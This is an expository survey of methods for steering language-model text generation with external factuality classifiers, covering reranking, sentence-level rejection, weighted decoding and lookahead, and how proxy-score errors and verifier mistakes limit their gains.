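# Failure modes of steering text generation with external factuality classifiers at decode time

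## How a factuality classifier is attached to a text generator

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. These models write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. Researchers call an invented or unsupported statement a hallucination. One group of remedies adds a second program, a factuality classifier, which scores text for factual accuracy. The system then favours text that scores well, either while the model is writing or after it has finished. This happens at decode time, when the trained model produces text and its weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed.

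The appeal of an external classifier is mostly practical. Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *KCTS*, point out that retraining a large model is expensive, that customers who use a model through a company's interface often cannot train it, and that heavy training on one task can make a model worse at others. An external classifier avoids these problems. It is harder to tell whether it makes the text truer, which depends partly on how the classifier is connected to the generator.

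### One token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or a couple of digits. Given a prompt x and a prefix, the text generated so far, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives each token's probability of coming next. The system picks a token, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y, written p(y|x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it.

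A decoding method uses the model's probabilities to choose tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. In an example from *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), it continues "I start a pot of" with "coffee". Taking the most probable token at each step may not produce the most probable text overall, so beam search keeps several prefixes, extends each with every possible next token and retains the few most probable results. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, which can be adjusted by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before the draw. A temperature close to zero turns sampling into greedy decoding, and a temperature above one makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen.

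The most probable output of a text generator is not always a good one. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch et al., 2024), a survey of decoding methods, describes a 2019 machine translation experiment in which exact search often found that the most probable translation was the empty string. The survey compares this to flipping a coin slightly biased toward heads 100 times, where the most likely single outcome is 100 heads but a typical outcome is a near-even mix. A score can therefore be informative about ordinary text and still be a poor guide at its maximum, which matters when adding a second score, such as a factuality classifier's.

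### Faithful and true

Two different properties go by the name "factual". Faithfulness is agreement with a given source document. Truthfulness is agreement with the world, whatever the source says. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people check one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, and one of their articles separates the two neatly. It reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and it never gave the year of the election. A summary saying that Goldsmith will stand in the 2016 election is true and unfaithful. (The human-written summary also supplied the year.)

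Conversely, a sentence copied from a source that is wrong can be faithful to the source but false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Wikipedia passage that says a film-maker won "various" debut-director awards for a film, while a table elsewhere in Wikipedia lists only one.

How much the difference between faithfulness and truthfulness matters depends on the generator. In the BBC summaries, over 90% of the material that systems added from outside the article was erroneous, so for the summarisers of 2020 a faithfulness score also worked reasonably well as a truthfulness score. In the same study, however, models with more pretraining added a larger share of true material, which a strict faithfulness score also penalises.

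"Factuality" can mean faithfulness to a source or truth about the world. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of twelve automatic measures, uses "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably. It requires a text to be faithful to its source regardless of real-world correctness, on the ground that real-world truth depends on the assessor's knowledge and beliefs. Knowing what a "factuality" score measures therefore requires knowing what the classifier compares the text with.

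### What goes in and what comes out

| Kind of classifier | Input | Output | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | A source text and a statement | Probability that the statement follows from the source | The source |
| Question-answering check | A source text and a generated text | Average agreement between two sets of answers | The source |
| Claim-by-claim checker | An answer, with access to a search engine or reference collection | A label for each claim, and the share supported | Retrieved evidence |
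| Token-level detector | The text, or the generator's internal states while producing it | A probability of error for each token | Patterns learned from labelled examples |
| Sample-disagreement detector | Several answers to one prompt | A measure of how far they diverge | The generator's other answers |

Entailment models were developed for an older language task, deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. To check factuality, they take the source as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis. If the source is long, designers must choose how to aggregate evidence across it. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) scores each claim against the whole document in one variant and against each sentence separately in others. One sentence-level rule marks a claim as contradicted if any sentence contradicts it; another averages over all the sentences that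 support or contradict the claim. If the model misreads a single sentence, the first rule can mark a good claim as contradicted, while the second only lowers its score somewhat.

A question-answering check is more indirect. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) describes one such system, QAGS. One model writes questions about a summary, and a second answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source article. The score is the average word overlap between the paired answers. In the paper's example, a summary of a rugby report says that Kevin Sinfield scored his first try of the season. Asked who scored their first try of the season, the answering model returns "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article, which lowers the score. The correlation with human judgements was 0.55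 on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail stories and only 0.17 on the terser BBC summaries, though QAGS beat the other automatic measures on both. A summary identical to its source would get a perfect score, which is one reason not to maximise the score by itself.

Claim-by-claim checkers can check text against sources beyond a supplied document. FActScore splits an answer into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. It then retrieves passages from a chosen knowledge source, such as Wikipedia, and labels each fact as supported or not. The answer's factual precision is the fraction of its facts that are supported. Labeling whole sentences would be less accurate because one sentence can mix supported and unsupported facts, as 40% of sentences did in biographies written by ChatGPT in early 2023.

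Later checkers differ over which statements to count. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), SAFE rewrites vague references and discards claims it classes as irrelevant, which critics say also removes many checkable claims, while VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could settle. The same answer can therefore receive different factual precision scores from different checkers. These pipelines are also slow. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports about 107 searches per answer for SAFE, 36 for FActScore and 19 for VeriScore. The paper's own checker, which groups related claims and reuses evidence, needed about three.

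Token-level detectors run faster because they skip the search at decode time. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained a linear probe, a weighted sum passed through a squashing function, on the generator's internal states. During generation, it gives each new token a probability of belonging to an invented name, date or citation. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the probe reached an AUC of 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of real entities from invented ones. Its training labels came from another language model with web search, which caught 81% of the errors that the researchers planted and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged entities, so some of the labels were wrong. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, use a separate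 small model, trained mainly on mathematics, that takes the text as input and scores every token.

The last kind consults no evidence. SelfCheckGPT samples more answers to the same prompt and checks whether they support or contradict the first. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely the probability is spread across the groups. These methods detect uncertainty, so a generator that repeats the same mistake every time will appear certain. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets under one protocol. The ranking changed with the task and the generator. Access to the generator's internals raised the best performance detectors could reach, but didn't reliably improve their performance.

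### Three places to attach it

The example below uses the prompt "Who wrote Frankenstein, and when did it first appear?" The novel first appeared in 1818. The scores are invented, and higher scores mean greater accuracy.

A classifier can score answers after the generator has finished them. Here the generator writes three complete answers, which all name Mary Shelley but date the book to 1816, 1818 and 1831 (the year of a revised edition). A classifier acting as a verifier scores them 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and the system returns the second. This is called reranking, or best-of-n, here with n = 3. It needs only the generator's text, and any of the classifiers above will work, including slow ones.

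The classifier can score each sentence as the generator writes it. If the generator writes "Mary Shelley wrote Frankenstein" and the score passes a threshold, the sentence stays. If the next sentence, "It first appeared in 1816", scores below the threshold, the system deletes it and has the generator try again from the end of the first sentence. *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* (Li, Channing et al., 2026) describes this method, which works with any hallucination detector. The system intervenes early because errors lead to more errors. For example, a model that has written a wrong date goes on to write text that fits it.

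**Token.** The prefix now reads "Mary Shelley wrote Frankenstein. It first appeared in 18", and the generator's leading candidates for the next token are "16", "18" and "31". Weighted decoding adds a multiple of the classifier's score to each logit before the system picks:

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Classifier score | Logit + 2 × score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.0 | 49% | 0.2 | 2.4 | 21% |
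| 18 | 1.8 | 40% | 0.9 | 3.6 | 70% |
| 31 | 0.5 | 11% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 9% |

Here the classifier has to be fast, because it runs on several candidates at every step. The system also needs the generator's logits, which many commercial interfaces don't expose. A claim-by-claim checker is too slow, because, as Obeso and colleagues note, a single sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches.

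Scoring a prefix is also difficult in principle. The example favors the method because the disputed token completes a checkable statement. Five tokens earlier, the prefix asserts nothing about dates, so no score could be right or wrong about them. Choi and colleagues argue more generally that support by evidence is well defined for a finished text, and that a score on a prefix can only approximate how well supported the finished text will be.

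### The common objective

All three arrangements approximate one target. If s(x,y) is the proxy score, the classifier's stand-in for the accuracy actually wanted, the steered system should produce answer y to prompt x with probability

π(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp(β · s(x,y)) / C(x)

where C(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The first factor keeps the output close to what the generator would have written anyway, and the second tilts it towards high scores. The number β sets the strength of the steering. At β = 0, as Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, spell out, the formula gives back the unsteered generator; as β grows without limit it leaves only the top-scoring answer among those the generator could produce. In between, β fixes an exchange rate. The answers dated 1818 and 1816 differ by 0.7 in score, so β = 2 multiplies the odds of the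 first against the second by exp(1.4), about 4, and β = 10 multiplies them by about 1,100.

The exponential is justified because the tilted distribution exactly maximizes the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the generator's distribution. The penalty is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives this result. If s is the logarithm of a classifier's probability that the text is accurate, the exponential factor becomes that probability raised to the power β, and setting β = 1 gives Bayes' rule. Some papers write 1/β where this report writes β, as Welleck and colleagues do in their formula for rewards. In those papers, a large β means weak steering.

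Computing C(x) would require scoring every possible answer, so no system does it. Best-of-n samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so n, instead of β, sets the strength of the tilt. Under simplifying assumptions, its output distribution approaches the tilted distribution, but the two can differ at ordinary values of n. A softer version picks one of the n answers at random with weights exp(β · s), and its divergence from the tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Rejecting passages replaces the exponential with a factor of one for passages that are kept and zero for those that are rejected. Weighted decoding applies the tilt at each token, and it matches the formula only if the prefix scores correctly predict the finished text's score.

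Retraining a model with reinforcement learning can target the same distribution, but it trains the preference into the weights, so the finished model runs without the classifier. Activation editing changes the internal values that determine the logits, whereas the methods described here act on the logits themselves or on the generated text.

The formula uses only the classifier's score, which can be written as s = a + e, where a is the text's actual accuracy and e is the classifier's error on that text. Then exp(βs) = exp(βa) · exp(βe), so an error in an answer's favour promotes it as much as an equal gain in accuracy would. If the evidence search returns a page about the revised edition of Frankenstein, the answer that gives the date as 1831 may score as well as the correct one, and the system will favour it just as strongly.

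Factuality checkers often accept claims that the evidence does not support. On a benchmark with human labels, Zheng and colleagues found that SAFE accepted 66% of such claims, FActScore 47%, and their own system 36%, the lowest rate in the comparison. These rates are for ordinary answers and may well be higher among answers selected for their high scores, because that selection also favors errors that raise the score. A higher average score after steering can therefore mean that the text is truer, that the classifier misjudges it more often, or both. Telling these apart requires a held-out judge, which is a person or metric that played no part in the steering.

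## Choosing among finished answers with a verifier

Reranking returns whichever of n finished answers the verifier scores highest. The answers can be separate samples or everything that survives a beam search. Reranking is the easiest form of steering to check because the verifier does not change the answers themselves. Researchers can have people grade both the answer the generator would have returned without the verifier and the one the verifier picked, then count how often the swap helped.

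Swapping one answer for another helps only if the pool contains a more accurate answer and the verifier finds it. The verifier has no influence over what the pool contains. In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew 16 answers per question for four collections of medical questions about images. In one collection, 82% of the pools held at least one correct answer. In the other three, the figure was between 61% and 66%, so every answer in the pool was wrong for 34% to 39% of the questions. Extra work by the generator doesn't always raise these shares. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model could zoom, crop and retrieve frames while it answered questions about videos, and the share of questions with a correct answer in the pool did not change.

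Even a fairly reliable verifier performs well below a perfect one. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tests this on school mathematics, where a program can check every answer, by deliberately flipping some of the verifier's verdicts. A small model solved 20.9% of the problems in one attempt, and 77.2% with 32 attempts and a perfect verifier. Flipping 10% of the verdicts cut that to 53.1%, and flipping 30% cut it to 28.7%, well below the 45.5% that the model reached by taking its most common answer without a verifier.

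Simple arithmetic explains the drop. Suppose one answer in 32 is right. A verifier that errs 10% of the time will accept about three of the 31 wrong answers, and if the system picks at random among the accepted answers, it will pick the right one about 27% of the time. The same paper includes a verifier that checked only the format of the answers. This verifier measured a real property of the text but did no better than picking at random.

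Factuality classifiers are at a greater disadvantage than this corrupted checker. The best of the claim-by-claim checkers described above accepted 36% of unsupported claims, and their errors follow patterns, unlike the flipped verdicts.

### Entailment models on news summaries

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, were the first to rerank summaries with entailment models. They began by paying crowdworkers to check 100 summaries from each of three systems against the original CNN and Daily Mail stories. A summary counted as incorrect if any sentence in it was unsupported. One system made errors in 8% of its summaries. Two newer systems, which reworded the stories more freely, made errors in 25% and 26%. Many errors joined a subject to the wrong half of a sentence. For example, one system produced "prince george is due to give birth" from a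 story about a duchess expecting her second child.

Their verifier scores a summary S of an article D as

σ(S) = (1/m) · Σⱼ max_{d ∈ D} N(d, sⱼ)

where m is the number of sentences in the summary and N(d, sⱼ) is the entailment model's probability that summary sentence sⱼ follows from article sentence d. The formula takes the maximum over the article because one supporting sentence is enough, and the average over the summary because every sentence ought to have support. The average is more forgiving than the crowdworkers were. Three sentences scoring 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40 average 0.77 and beat three that score 0.75 each, although the first summary probably contains an error. The maximum has its own weakness, since a false sentence passes if any one sentence in a long article happens to set off a high probability.

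To compare entailment models, Falke and colleagues took 200 articles from the validation data, drew five summaries of each from a beam of 100, and had workers label all 1,000 summaries as correct or incorrect. They compared the models only on the 107 articles whose five summaries included both kinds.

| Chosen by | Incorrect summaries | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's own ranking | 42.1% | | |
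| Random choice | 50.7% | 16 | 26 |
| Decomposable attention (DA) | 51.4% | 13 | 23 |
| Stacked encoders (SSE) | 45.8% | 18 | 22 |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 23 | 20 |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 24 | 20 |
| BERT | 28.0% | 25 | 10 |

The worst model did slightly worse than random choice. The generator's own ranking beat random choice by more than eight points, so its probabilities carried some information about accuracy. Reranking sets those probabilities aside, so a verifier has to provide more information than they did. Only BERT clearly did so, since chance alone would produce a split as lopsided as 25 against 10 about 2% of the time.

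The size of that gain depends on the sample. Falke and colleagues picked the 107 articles from an original 200 so that a perfect verifier could have reached zero errors. For each of the other 93, the five summaries were either all correct or all incorrect, so choosing among them could not change the number of errors. BERT's net gain of 15 summaries is 14 percentage points on the 107 articles and 7.5 on all 200.

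Results differed in the final test, where Falke and colleagues used ESIM to rerank all 100 candidates for each of 100 test articles and had workers check the winners. Incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%, with 11 improved and 14 worsened. Twenty-five coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 69% of the time, so the test shows no reliable effect in either direction. It also left out the best verifier, the fine-tuned BERT model, which was not available at the time. On the validation data, ESIM had helped barely as often as it hurt. In the final test it had to choose among 100 candidates instead of five, which gives a verifier more chances to rank an incorrect summary first.

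One example shows how such mistakes arise. A news story reported that a house built for a former Australian prime minister, Malcolm Fraser, and his wife had opened for inspection a day after his death. One candidate summary correctly named the couple as the people the house was built for. Another read "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". The models gave these probabilities that each followed from the story:

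| Candidate | InferSent | DA | SSE | ESIM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 34% | 86% | 54% | 94% | 99% |
| Incorrect | 99% | 96% | 99% | 96% | 96% |

All five models accepted the false sentence with near certainty, and only BERT scored the true one higher, by three points. Nearly all the words in the false sentence come from the story, in the same order. Falke and colleagues point to earlier findings that entailment models rely on word overlap, and to the difference between news prose and the models' training text.

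Models that did well on standard entailment benchmarks did not necessarily rerank well. Given 373 pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, ESIM preferred the incorrect one 32.4% of the time and BERT 35.9%, compared with 16.1% for people. On whole summaries, BERT did better than ESIM.

### Four metrics on the same candidates

In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) took the 2019 result as a reason to rerank with metrics made for checking summaries instead of general entailment models. They describe the model that failed the 2019 test as the best-ranking one, but it was ESIM, and BERT had ranked better. They reranked the ten candidates from each beam search by BART-large, a summariser with 406 million parameters, on CNN and Daily Mail stories and on XSum, a collection of one-sentence BBC summaries.

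Wan and colleagues used four metrics. BS-Fact compares the summary's words with the most similar words in the article. FactCC is a classifier that labels a summary as consistent or inconsistent with its source. DAE checks the grammatical links between words and counts a sentence as wrong if it rejects any link. QuestEval generates and answers questions, much as QAGS does. They then reranked with each metric alone and scored the top-ranked summaries with all four. The results on the BBC articles are below; a lower DAE figure is better.

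| Reranked by | BS-Fact | FactCC | DAE errors | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (top of beam) | 89.45 | 22.97 | 63.49 | 37.05 |
| BS-Fact | 90.15 | 22.10 | 56.33 | 37.98 |
| FactCC | 89.44 | 41.93 | 63.47 | 37.01 |
| DAE | 89.54 | 23.27 | 50.82 | 37.28 |
| QuestEval | 89.61 | 23.07 | 60.35 | 41.17 |
| Composite of all four | 89.79 | 40.11 | 51.48 | 40.10 |

Reranking by FactCC raised the FactCC score by 19 points but did not change the other three metrics. Judged by FactCC alone, the summaries would seem nearly twice as reliable. By contrast, selecting by BS-Fact cut DAE errors by seven points and raised QuestEval by almost one, and selecting by QuestEval cut DAE errors by three. Wan and colleagues conclude that optimising one metric generally improves the others. This is true of those pairs but not of FactCC on the BBC articles, where selecting by any other single metric changed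 the FactCC score by less than a point.

FactCC might be detecting real errors that the others miss, or the reranker might be collecting summaries that FactCC misjudges. Correlations with human judgement don't show which explanation is right. On BBC summaries that people had marked, the usual measure gives a correlation of 0.07 for FactCC and 0.20 for BS-Fact. A rank-based measure reverses the order, with 0.19 for FactCC and 0.09 for BS-Fact. All four correlations are low for a score used to decide which text a reader sees.

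### Combining verifiers

The composite in the last row of the table is a weighted sum. Wan and colleagues fitted the weights by linear regression to summaries that people had marked for faithfulness, which gave

composite = 0.29 · FactCC − 0.29 · DAE + 1.97 · BS-Fact + 0.94 · QuestEval − 1.91

with every score on a scale from 0 to 1. Reranking by this sum came close to the best result on each metric at once.

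A combination helps when its members make different mistakes. Write each metric's score as the text's accuracy plus an error, as before, and suppose that the errors of m metrics all have variance v and that any two of them have correlation r. The error of their plain average then has variance

v · (r + (1 − r)/m)

If each metric's error has variance v and any two metrics' errors have correlation r, averaging four metrics reduces the error variance to a quarter of v when r is 0, but only to 62% of v when r is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more metrics never brings it below half of v. If all the metrics miss the same kind of error, r is 1 for that kind and averaging does not help. These four metrics all compare the summary with the article, so no weighting of them can catch an error that the summary repeats from the article. If every candidate is wrong, the composite can only select a wrong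 one.

A flaw in one metric can also affect a composite that includes it. Multiplying each metric's change in the table by its weight shows that about 41% of the composite's gain on the BBC articles came from FactCC, 29% from DAE, 24% from QuestEval and 6% from BS-Fact, which has the largest weight but hardly varies between candidates. The largest share therefore came from FactCC, whose gains were not matched by gains on the other metrics. Wan and colleagues again found improvements on FactCC, DAE and QuestEval in a third collection, of how-to articles, but the composite contains all three, so none of them was a held-out metric.

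Later work combines many more verifiers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) used 33, a mix of reward models and language models prompted as judges, to choose among answers from Llama 3.3 70B on reasoning and mathematics tasks. The verifiers' success rates on the same task differed by up to 37.5 points, so a plain average gave poor verifiers too much weight. Weights learned from correct labels beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points, but learning them used labels for every answer. With labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average.

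The Weaver system mostly avoids labels by estimating each verifier's accuracy from its pattern of agreement with the others. The estimate assumes that one verifier's mistakes are independent of another's, given whether the answer is correct. Two verifiers that make the same mistake for the same reason break this assumption, and the method will count their agreement as evidence of reliability.

Models from different companies share mistakes about facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about past closing prices of the S&P 500 share index. Both were over 90% accurate, but they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict. Using a second company's model as the verifier therefore gives some protection, but less than it would if the two models failed independently.

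### Scoring the likely ending

Reranking is limited to the ten candidates that beam search happened to keep. Wan and colleagues also tried lookahead, which consults the metric while the summary is still taking shape. For each possible next token yₜ it computes

f(yₜ) = log P(y₁…ₜ | x) + w · max h(y₁…ₜ₊ₗ, x)

The first term is the generator's log-probability of the prefix up to and including the new token, given the article x. For the second term, the generator drafts l more tokens and h scores the result for faithfulness. If there are several drafts, the highest score is used. The weight w sets how much this score counts.

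In the experiments, the system took the five most probable next tokens, completed the summary greedily from each one, and scored the five finished summaries with BS-Fact. It then discarded the drafts, kept the tokens with the best total scores, and repeated the process for the next token. In the paper's illustration, the generator gives "World" a higher probability than "British" as the next word, but the draft that continues from "World" ends with an invented detail, so the system chooses "British".

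The gains depended on scoring complete drafts. Wan and colleagues repeated the experiment with l = 0, so that the metric scored only the unfinished summary. With greedy decoding on the BBC articles, the DAE error rate fell from 65.4 to 64.1, compared with 60.5 when the metric scored complete drafts. On CNN and Daily Mail stories, scoring prefixes slightly raised DAE errors and lowered QuestEval by half a point, while scoring complete drafts improved both. Metrics made for whole summaries give poor guidance on fragments, a problem Choi and colleagues described in general terms.

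Wan and colleagues also had people rate 200 summaries per system, with three workers voting on each. The first column below gives the share of BBC summaries that the workers judged free of factual errors. The other columns give the automatic scores on the full test set.

| Decoding | Fully factual (people) | FactCC | DAE errors | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.0% | 23.53 | 65.35 | 36.51 |
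| Beam search | 43.5% | 22.97 | 63.49 | 37.05 |
| Beam, reranked by composite | 49.5% | 40.11 | 51.48 | 40.10 |
| Beam with lookahead | 56.5% | 23.38 | 50.04 | 39.24 |

Both methods helped, but by less than some of the automatic scores imply. Reranking added six points over beam search, which could be chance, since the standard error on such a difference is around five points with 200 summaries per system. Lookahead added 13 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. The paper's text puts lookahead five points ahead of reranking, but its table shows seven. The share of summaries with a major error fell from 44.5% with beam search to 36.5% with reranking and 31.5% with lookahead. On CNN and Daily Mail stories, workers already found 98% of the beam-search summaries fully factual, which left almost no room for improvement.

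The table also adds to the doubt about FactCC. The workers rated lookahead highest, although it left the FactCC score almost unchanged. Composite reranking raised the score by 17 points but came second. If that rise had reflected greater accuracy, the workers would probably have rated composite reranking above lookahead. The two methods differ in more than their effect on FactCC, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it favours the view that much of the rise came from summaries that FactCC misjudged.

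A summary can also become more faithful by copying more of the article. Wan and colleagues checked for this with MINT, a measure of how far a summary departs from the source's wording. Compared with beam search, lookahead lowered abstractiveness by 7.3% and raised the share of fully factual summaries by 29.9%, both in relative terms. Some drift towards copying is expected, because BS-Fact scores are higher for summaries that resemble the article. When they replaced h with a mixture of three parts BS-Fact to one part MINT, the summaries regained some abstractiveness but lost a little faithfulness. Readers asked to pick the most and least informative of five summaries favoured lookahead on both collections, although their agreement with each other was low.

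Lookahead is slow because it discards most of the text it generates. It took 3 seconds per summary, compared with 0.39 for greedy decoding. Wan and colleagues cut this to 0.49 seconds and kept part of the improvement by training a new model to imitate the lookahead summaries, but this replaces steering at decode time with retraining.

### Answers that carry their own evidence

Answers to open questions often have no source document to compare them with. Two systems from 2021 and 2022 had the generator supply one. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI's system of the same name, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered with quoted references. It wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. The reward model had been trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. People preferred the chosen answer to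 a single unselected answer 68% of the time.

That figure measures preference, which combines accuracy with coherence and usefulness. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure encourages a model to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing. When asked whether a wish will succeed, the system relied on an unreliable page and replied that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought".

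Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, had raters judge whether each answer from DeepMind's GopherCite was a plausible reply and whether its quotation supported it. On 115 factual questions, using the verifier to choose the best of 64 answers raised the share that passed both tests from 50.4% to 80.0%. When the system also replied "I don't know" to the 30% of questions with the lowest verifier scores, about 90% of its remaining answers passed.

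The gain from 50% to 80% was in faithfulness to quotations that the system itself chose, and answers rated plausible and supported could still be false. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite, this time choosing the best of 16 answers, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. The original Gopher model, without search or reranking, scored 21.2% on the second measure. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The verifier received only the question, answer and quotation, not the rest of the page, so it had little chance of detecting that a quotation came from a joke, an advertisement or the plot of a novel.

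### Current models

Verifiers have improved a great deal since these experiments. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) tested 13 large language models on claims paired with evidence. OpenAI's o1, with a few worked examples in its prompt, did best, with a macro F1 of 88.7, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to missed errors and false alarms on each label. MiniCheck, a much smaller verifier with seven billion parameters, did much worse on claims that take several steps of reasoning to check. The amount of compute a verifier needs matters for reranking, because it must run on every candidate.

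*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests verifiers on a task close to best-of-4 selection. Each of 475 factual prompts came with four answers, only one of them accurate, so random choice would be right 25% of the time. The best verifier in its table, a judge built on Qwen2.5-72B, picked the accurate answer 87.2% of the time, compared with 82.7% for Claude Opus 4 and 75.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results are far better than any Falke and colleagues found, but the task is easier than real reranking in two ways. Every set of four contained an accurate answer, and some of the inaccurate ones came from models instructed to insert subtle errors, which may differ from the errors models make without such instructions. Two language models had to agree on each label, so a verifier that shared their blind spots would not be penalized for them.

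Direct tests of using an external verifier to choose among a current model's answers to factual questions are hard to find. The closest is in *LoHoSearch* (2026), a collection of difficult questions that require long searches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 9.3% of the questions correctly with one attempt, and at least one of 16 attempts was correct for 38.3% of them. Choosing the answer in which the model expressed the most confidence raised accuracy to 24.6%, a little over half of the available gain. However, this method relies on the generator's own confidence rather than an external verifier, so it would choose a wrong answer whenever the generator was most confident in that answer.

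Davidson and colleagues found that models can often recognise facts they cannot produce, which gives some reason to expect a separate check to work. GPT 5.4 gave the right final score for half of a sample of NBA games from 2013. When shown a score and asked whether it was right, it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If those two judgements are independent, then given one true score and one false one, the model accepts only the true one 70% of the time, only the false one 2.4% of the time, and both or neither the remaining 27% of the time. Davidson and colleagues did not test reranking, and their false scores were altered versions of the true ones. The wrong answers in a real pool are the generator's own guesses, which a similar model may reject less often.

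The advantage also shrinks where facts change. Davidson and colleagues trained small open models on invented facts, then on revised versions of them. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to verify, they accepted both the old answer and the new one. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a milder form of this on the weekly Billboard music chart, where they were less likely to reject a song that had held the position in a neighbouring week than another song from the top ten. Additional reasoning did not help overall, and it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both true and false statements. If a pool contains both last year's answer and this year's, a verifier with this problem passes both, and the system's choice between them does not depend on which is current.

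## Rejecting passages and searching ahead during generation

Reranking accepts or rejects an answer as a whole, even when it contains both true and false sentences. Checking the text during generation allows a system to drop the false sentences and keep the true ones. Wan and colleagues' lookahead method made such checks for single tokens of a summary, using the source article as the reference. Most of the methods below have no such document.

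### Sentence-by-sentence rejection

The rejection method in the Frankenstein example comes from Li and colleagues, who call it SHARS, short for segment-wise hallucination rejection sampling. Their detector is a version of semantic entropy. A segment is one sentence, and each sentence goes through the same steps:

1. The generator writes the sentence.
2. The system splits it into claims and attaches to each claim the name of its subject, so that "she was born in London" does not lose track of who was born.
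3. It writes several questions about each claim and has the generator answer each question several times, listing every valid answer.
4. It groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If the average over a claim's questions exceeds a threshold, the claim counts as hallucinated.
5. If every claim passes, the sentence stays. If none passes, the system discards it. If some pass, the generator writes a new sentence from those claims alone.
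6. The generator continues from the text that remains.

The entropy in step 4 is

H = −Σ p(C) · log p(C)

where p(C) is the probability of all answers with the meaning C. If every answer dates Frankenstein to 1818, H is 0. If 80% of the probability is on 1818 and 20% on 1831, H is 0.50. Step 3 asks for every valid answer because a question such as "What did Mary Shelley write?" has several, and a well-informed generator that named a different novel each time would otherwise look uncertain.

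The system leaves a discarded sentence in the generator's context for a while, but not in the detector's. The generator then tends to move on to a new point instead of repeating the claim. Generation stops at the natural end of the answer, at a length limit, or when a set number of sentences in a row have failed completely. If those failures come at the start, the system gives no answer.

Li and colleagues tested SHARS with Qwen3-32B on FActScore's biography prompts. The table compares SHARS with greedy decoding and Self-Endorse, an earlier method that also relies on agreement between samples.

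| Method | Prompts answered | Unsupported claims | Supported claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 99.5% | 8.8 | 9.7 | 52.4% |
| Self-Endorse | 91.8% | 4.9 | 8.4 | 63.2% |
| SHARS, tuned for information | 92.9% | 4.2 | 11.7 | 73.5% |
| SHARS, tuned for precision | 82.4% | 3.1 | 11.1 | 78.4% |

The number of supported claims went up, so SHARS did not gain precision just by writing less. Some of the gain could still come from refusing the hardest prompts. In the extreme case where every refused prompt would have produced a biography with no supported claims, and all biographies are equally long, refusals alone would raise precision from 52.4% to about 56% at the first setting and 63% at the second. Rejection and rewriting would then account for at least 17 of the 21 points gained at the first setting and 15 of the 26 at the second.

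FActScore is a held-out metric here, so the result is more convincing than a rise in the detector's own score would be, but FActScore is not very accurate. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had people check 786 claims from biographies using the whole internet, and FActScore's labels matched theirs on only 70%. The main reason was that FActScore checks claims against a single Wikipedia page and rejects true ones that appear elsewhere. A method that steers the generator towards well-known facts may therefore gain a few points by avoiding true but obscure claims.

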